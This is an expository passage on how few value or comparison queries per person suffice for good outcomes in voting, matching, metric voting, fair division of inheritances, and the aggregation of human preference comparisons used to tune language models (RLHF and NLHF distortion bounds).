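1. The elicitor asks for the value of the favourite and hears $320.
2. It looks for the last bundle in the member's ranking that is worth at least 1/32 as much, or $10. Bisection finds this cut-off in ten questions, starting with the bundle in the middle of the ranking.
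3. It counts the favourite at $320, every other bundle above the cut-off at $10, and every bundle below it at zero.
4. It does the same for the other members and picks the bundle with the highest total.

The chosen bundle has at least 1/64 of the best possible welfare. Above the cut-off, the elicitor undervalues a bundle by a factor of at most 32, so the values it counts in the best bundle add up to at most 32 times the chosen bundle's welfare. Each value it ignores below the cut-off is less than 1/32 of the value of that member's favourite. The favourites' values add up to at most 1,024 times the chosen bundle's welfare, so the ignored values add at most another 32 times that welfare.

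This takes eleven questions per member, whereas asking eleven questions from the top down would guarantee only 1/94 of the best welfare. Using nine cut-offs, at a half, a quarter and so on down to 1/512 of the favourite's value, raises the guarantee to a quarter of the best welfare and takes at most 91 questions per member. In general, order log m value queries per voter give a distortion of order √m, and order (log m)² give a constant distortion.

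The advantage appears only with hundreds of options. With 64 options, seven questions guarantee 1/16 with a single cut-off and 1/10 from the top down.

These methods work even if voters know their values only approximately. If every answer is within a constant factor of the voter's true value, the guarantees get worse by only a constant factor. This matters because stated values can be quite inaccurate, but it doesn't cover a voter whose answers are wildly wrong.

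*Beyond the worst case* (2023) proves that any deterministic method with constant distortion needs at least order log m value queries per voter. Amanatidis and colleagues had conjectured that this many would also be enough, according to the survey *Distortion in Social Choice Problems* (2021).

The elicitor could also ask each voter to list every option worth more than some threshold. *The Distortion of Threshold Approval Matching* (2024) reports that one well-chosen threshold is enough for a distortion of order √m. Each voter answers only one question, but has to consider every option to answer it.

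### Where to ask a second question

The choice of questions matters most when the elicitor can ask only two questions per person. *Don't Roll the Dice, Ask Twice* (Amanatidis, Birmpas and colleagues, 2022) studies this case for *one-sided matching*, in which n agents each receive one of n items. Suppose 100 employees have ranked 100 offices. The elicitor has to ask each employee how much they value their favourite office, since it could otherwise miss a value of any size. Which office to ask about second is much less obvious.

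The method uses ten imaginary copies of every office. In any order, each employee takes the office they like best among the copies that are left. The elicitor can work out these choices from the rankings, without asking any questions. It then asks each employee what the office they took is worth to them, and assigns the real offices to maximise the total of the reported values, counting all other values as zero.

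To see why this works, compare the result with the best possible assignment. Some employees would get an office there that the elicitor didn't ask them about. They fall into two groups:

- *Employees who would get a better office than the one they took.* That office must have run out of copies before their turn. The 100 employees take 100 copies in all, so at most ten offices run out, and this group has at most ten members. Each would gain no more than their favourite office is worth, which the elicitor knows.
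- *Employees who would get an office no better than the one they took.* At most ten employees took the same office. Their total value in the best assignment is therefore at most ten times what the elicitor could achieve by giving each office to whichever of them reported the highest value for it.

Each of the two groups contributes at most ten times the chosen assignment's welfare to the best assignment, and the values the elicitor asked about contribute at most as much as the chosen assignment's welfare, so with 100 agents the best assignment is at most 21 times as good. For n agents the bound is 1 + 2√n, and no deterministic method with two value queries per agent can improve on order √n. A method that uses only rankings can achieve order √n only if it chooses at random and the agents' values are normalised.

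With λ value queries per agent, the distortion must be at least of order n^(1/λ) for any fixed λ. Ebadian and Shah's *Every Bit Helps* extends the two-query result to more queries and achieves this bound. *A Few Queries Go a Long Way* (2020) had earlier studied how distortion in matching falls as the number of queries grows.

*The Distortion of Stable Matching* (2026) finds that one value query per agent is enough for a distortion of 2 when the matching also has to be stable, meaning that no two agents would both rather be matched with each other than with their assigned partners. Getting a distortion much closer to 1 can take a number of queries proportional to the number of agents.

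For voting, the two-query method asks each voter about their favourite option and their favourite within a small set. The elicitor chooses the set so that, for any option outside it, at most √m voters prefer that option to everything in the set. Amanatidis and colleagues can guarantee that such a set exists when the number of options is at least proportional to the number of voters, as when a small committee considers a long list of job applicants.

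| What the elicitor learns from each voter | Assumption | Distortion, up to constant factors |
|---|---|---|
| A ranking | Values add up to 1 | m² |
| A ranking, with a partly random choice of winner | Values add up to 1 | √m on average |
| A ranking and one value | None | m |
| A ranking and two values | Number of options at least proportional to number of voters | √m |
| A ranking and order log m values | None | √m |
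| A ranking and order (log m)² values | None | constant |

### When distance limits the damage

Rankings do much better when voters' costs are distances. In *metric distortion*, every voter and option has a position, and an option's cost to a voter is the distance between them. The aim is to choose the option with the smallest total distance to the voters. The space can have any number of dimensions, unlike the line used for single-peaked preferences. The elicitor doesn't know anyone's position, only that distances obey the triangle inequality, meaning that a detour through a third point is never shorter than the direct route.

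Suppose a town is choosing between two sites for a library, a and b, which are 2 km apart. Half of its 100 residents live next to b, and the other half live midway between the sites but vote for a. If the town picks a, the residents' total distance to the library is 50 × 2 + 50 × 1 = 150 km, which is 3 times the 50 km for b. The votes are tied, so a rule that picks b would do equally badly in a town where half the residents live next to a and the other half live midway but vote for b.

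No deterministic rule can therefore guarantee a distortion below 3. The Copeland rule, which picks the option that wins the most pairwise majority votes, has a distortion of 5. In 2019 Kamesh Munagala and Kangning Wang found a rule with a distortion of 4.236, and a year later Vasilis Gkatzelis and colleagues found one with a distortion of 3. These figures don't depend on the number of options. The triangle inequality prevents cases where a few voters care a lot about a choice that hardly matters to anyone else, because two options that are close together are at similar distances from every voter.

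The elicitor doesn't need complete rankings for this. Ebadian, Halpern and Micha point out in *Metric Distortion with Elicited Pairwise Comparisons* that the Plurality Veto rule achieves a distortion of 3 with at most 2m − 2 comparisons per voter, where m is the number of options. Each option starts with one point for every voter who likes it best. The voters then take turns removing a point from the option they like least among those that still have points, and the last option with a point wins. With 50 options, each voter answers at most 98 comparison queries, whereas a complete ranking can take 237. In another version, half the voters give points and most of the others remove them. No voter then answers more than 49 queries, and the distortion is still constant.

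With far fewer comparisons, the elicitor can't guarantee constant distortion. With m options and t comparison queries per voter, the distortion is at least m/t − 1. Suppose there are 50 options and five queries per voter. Each voter's queries cover at most ten options, so the average option comes up for at most a fifth of the voters. Some option x therefore never comes up for at least four fifths of them. If the elicitor rejects x, those voters might all be located next to x. If it chooses x, they might all be far from x and next to the other options. Either mistake can make the total distance nine times the minimum.

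Ebadian and colleagues match this bound up to a constant factor with a knockout procedure. A first batch of voters picks a winner from a group of t + 1 options, the winner joins the next group, and a new batch of voters picks again. The elicitor never has to go back to a voter, but each voter's questions depend on that voter's previous answers and on those of earlier voters. If the elicitor must fix all the questions in advance, the best possible distortion rises to order m²/t. For 50 options and five queries, the two formulas give 10 and 500 before constant factors, so a printed questionnaire could be much worse than an interactive one.

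### Tuning language models on people's choices

Developers of language models also have to aggregate a few comparisons from each of many people. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people choose between pairs of responses, and the developers fit a single Bradley–Terry model to all the choices as if one person had made them. They then train the language model to produce responses that score well under the fitted model. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how much average utility users can lose when they disagree.

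They assume that each user has utilities between 0 and 1 and makes random mistakes that follow the Bradley–Terry model, with every difference in utility multiplied by a number β. A higher β means choices follow utilities more reliably. As with a single agent, the frequency of mistakes gives information about the size of the differences in utility. In the example of the 100 voters, if β is 5, the 51 people who slightly prefer a choose it only 52.5% of the time, while the other 49 choose b 99.3% of the time. Option b therefore wins 73% of all comparisons, and the group correctly chooses it. Option a would win only if β were above about 196.

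The correction is incomplete because the probability of choosing an option doesn't rise in a straight line with the difference in utility. If it did, the votes would simply add up the users' utilities. Since it doesn't, two populations with different best responses can produce the same percentages. When each user answers one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)).

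The bound is 1.08 when β is 1 and 2.53 when β is 5. Unlike the bounds for error-free rankings, it doesn't grow with the number of responses, but it grows without limit as β rises and the mistakes disappear.

Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) reaches this bound. It looks for a mixture of responses that no other mixture would beat on average in users' comparisons. RLHF has a distortion of at least about β, roughly twice as much. Developers also usually keep the tuned model close to the original one. Under that restriction, NLHF has the same guarantee, but the distortion of RLHF can grow exponentially with β, or be unbounded even at a fixed β if the pairs are sampled unfavourably. These are worst cases over all possible populations, so they don't show how much real users lose.

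For the same kind of noisy voters, *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (2026) finds identical upper bounds on distortion for Copeland and for the Borda rule, which scores each option by the share of comparisons it wins. Counting only first choices does much worse, because its distortion grows at least as fast as the smaller of e^β and m.

Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, use a system's information about its users to give different people different responses. Their method still uses one comparison per user, and it achieves the bound of Gölz and colleagues simultaneously for every group in a list of overlapping groups. They tested it on people's ratings of four coffees, giving the program only one simulated comparison per person. In the worst-off group, the average distortion was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for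 NLHF.

Stronger assumptions can remove the distortion. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* assumes that a voter's utility is a weighted sum of an option's attributes, and that every voter's weight vector has the same length (norm). One comparison per voter is then sufficient to find the option with the highest welfare, given enough voters, and two are sufficient to recover the whole distribution of weights. If the elicitor asks about pairs that differ in random directions, the average answer points in the direction of the voters' average weights. But this works only because the equal lengths fix how much each voter's preferences count, which comparisons can't reveal.

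Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, favor measuring how strongly people prefer one response to another. They prove that no method based only on comparisons can reliably find the model people would like best, because comparisons don't show whether correcting a fact in one answer matters more than improving the style of another. They gathered 25,000 judgements of how much people would pay for better responses. Models tuned with these judgements did better on later tests than models tuned on comparisons alone.

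### Fair shares without numbers

Two heirs are dividing a painting and a piano. Ann values them at 60 and 50, and Ben values them at 1,000 and 10. Giving Ben the painting and Ann the piano produces a total of 1,050, and the reverse produces 70. Comparisons can't show which division has the higher total, since both heirs prefer the painting. But if the goal is only to avoid envy, the elicitor doesn't have to add Ann's values to Ben's. It can use comparison queries to find out whether each heir would rather have the other's share. Multiplying all of Ben's values by ten would change the totals but not whether he envies Ann.

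Only one heir can get the painting, so some envy is unavoidable. The usual goal is therefore *envy-freeness up to one item* (EF1), which allows an agent to envy another if removing a single item from the other's bundle would end the envy. Both ways of dividing the painting and the piano are EF1, including the one that loses most of the welfare.

Bu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Fair Division of Indivisible Goods with Comparison-Based Queries*, look for EF1 divisions among agents with additive utilities. Two heirs can use a version of "I cut, you choose". The elicitor puts the goods in a row and uses bisection to find the last good for which the first heir would rather have everything on its right than everything on its left. It cuts the row just after that good, and the second heir chooses a side. Whichever side the first heir gets, any envy would end if the other side lost the good next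 to the cut. With 1,400 goods, the cut takes about eleven comparisons and the choice takes one.

The number of comparisons grows only as log m for m goods, and Bu and colleagues achieve the same rate for three agents. They also prove that no method can do better than order log m, even for two agents with identical values. Hoon Oh, Ariel Procaccia and Warut Suksompong earlier found EF1 divisions for two or three agents with order log m value queries. So asking for values reduces the number of queries by at most a constant factor, whereas in voting a few values can greatly improve the guarantee.

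For more agents, the method that Oh and colleagues analysed takes order nm value queries, where n is the number of agents and m the number of items. *Logarithmic Comparison-Query Complexity for EF1 Allocations* (Lin, Tao and colleagues, 2026) has since shown that order n⁸ log m comparisons are enough to find an EF1 allocation of goods or chores for any n. Two value queries can replace any comparison, so this result also reduces the number of value queries needed when a few agents divide a very large number of goods.

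Comparisons are less suited to *proportionality*, which requires each of n agents to get at least 1/n of the total value by their own valuation. Suppose three agents divide three goods, and one agent values the goods at 0, x and 1, with x strictly between 0 and 1. The good worth x is a fair share for that agent only if x is at least ½. But the agent would answer every comparison between bundles the same way for any x between 0 and 1, so the elicitor can't tell whether the share is fair. There may be no bundle worth exactly a third of the total to compare it with.

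Bu and colleagues get around this with a test that has to be right only in clear cases. To judge a bundle B, the elicitor lines up the other goods and divides the line into pieces, ending each piece as soon as the agent prefers it to B. If goods are left over after n − 1 pieces, B is worth less than 1/n of the total. If the goods run out first, B would be worth at least 1/n of the total with one more good added. Sometimes both statements are true, and then either answer is acceptable.

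With this test, order n⁴ log m comparisons are enough to give every agent a bundle that is at most one item short of proportional. The same method guarantees each agent half of their *maximin share*, the most they could be sure of getting if they divided the goods into n bundles and received the worst one. Lin and colleagues report that later work reduced the count to order n³ log m.

Checking a division can be harder than finding one. Lin and colleagues show that verifying that a given division is EF1 takes order m comparisons, even for two agents with identical values. A stricter standard requires that removing *any* item from the other's bundle end the envy. Oh and colleagues prove that a deterministic method needs order m value queries to meet this standard, even for additive utilities.

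The n⁸ in the newest bound also limits its practical use. Lin and colleagues mention ten siblings who used Spliddit, a fair-division website, to divide an inheritance of roughly 1,400 goods. For ten agents, n⁸ alone is 100 million. The siblings could instead each rank all the goods and then take turns picking, which always gives an EF1 division. Ranking the goods takes each sibling about 13,000 comparisons or 1,400 value queries.
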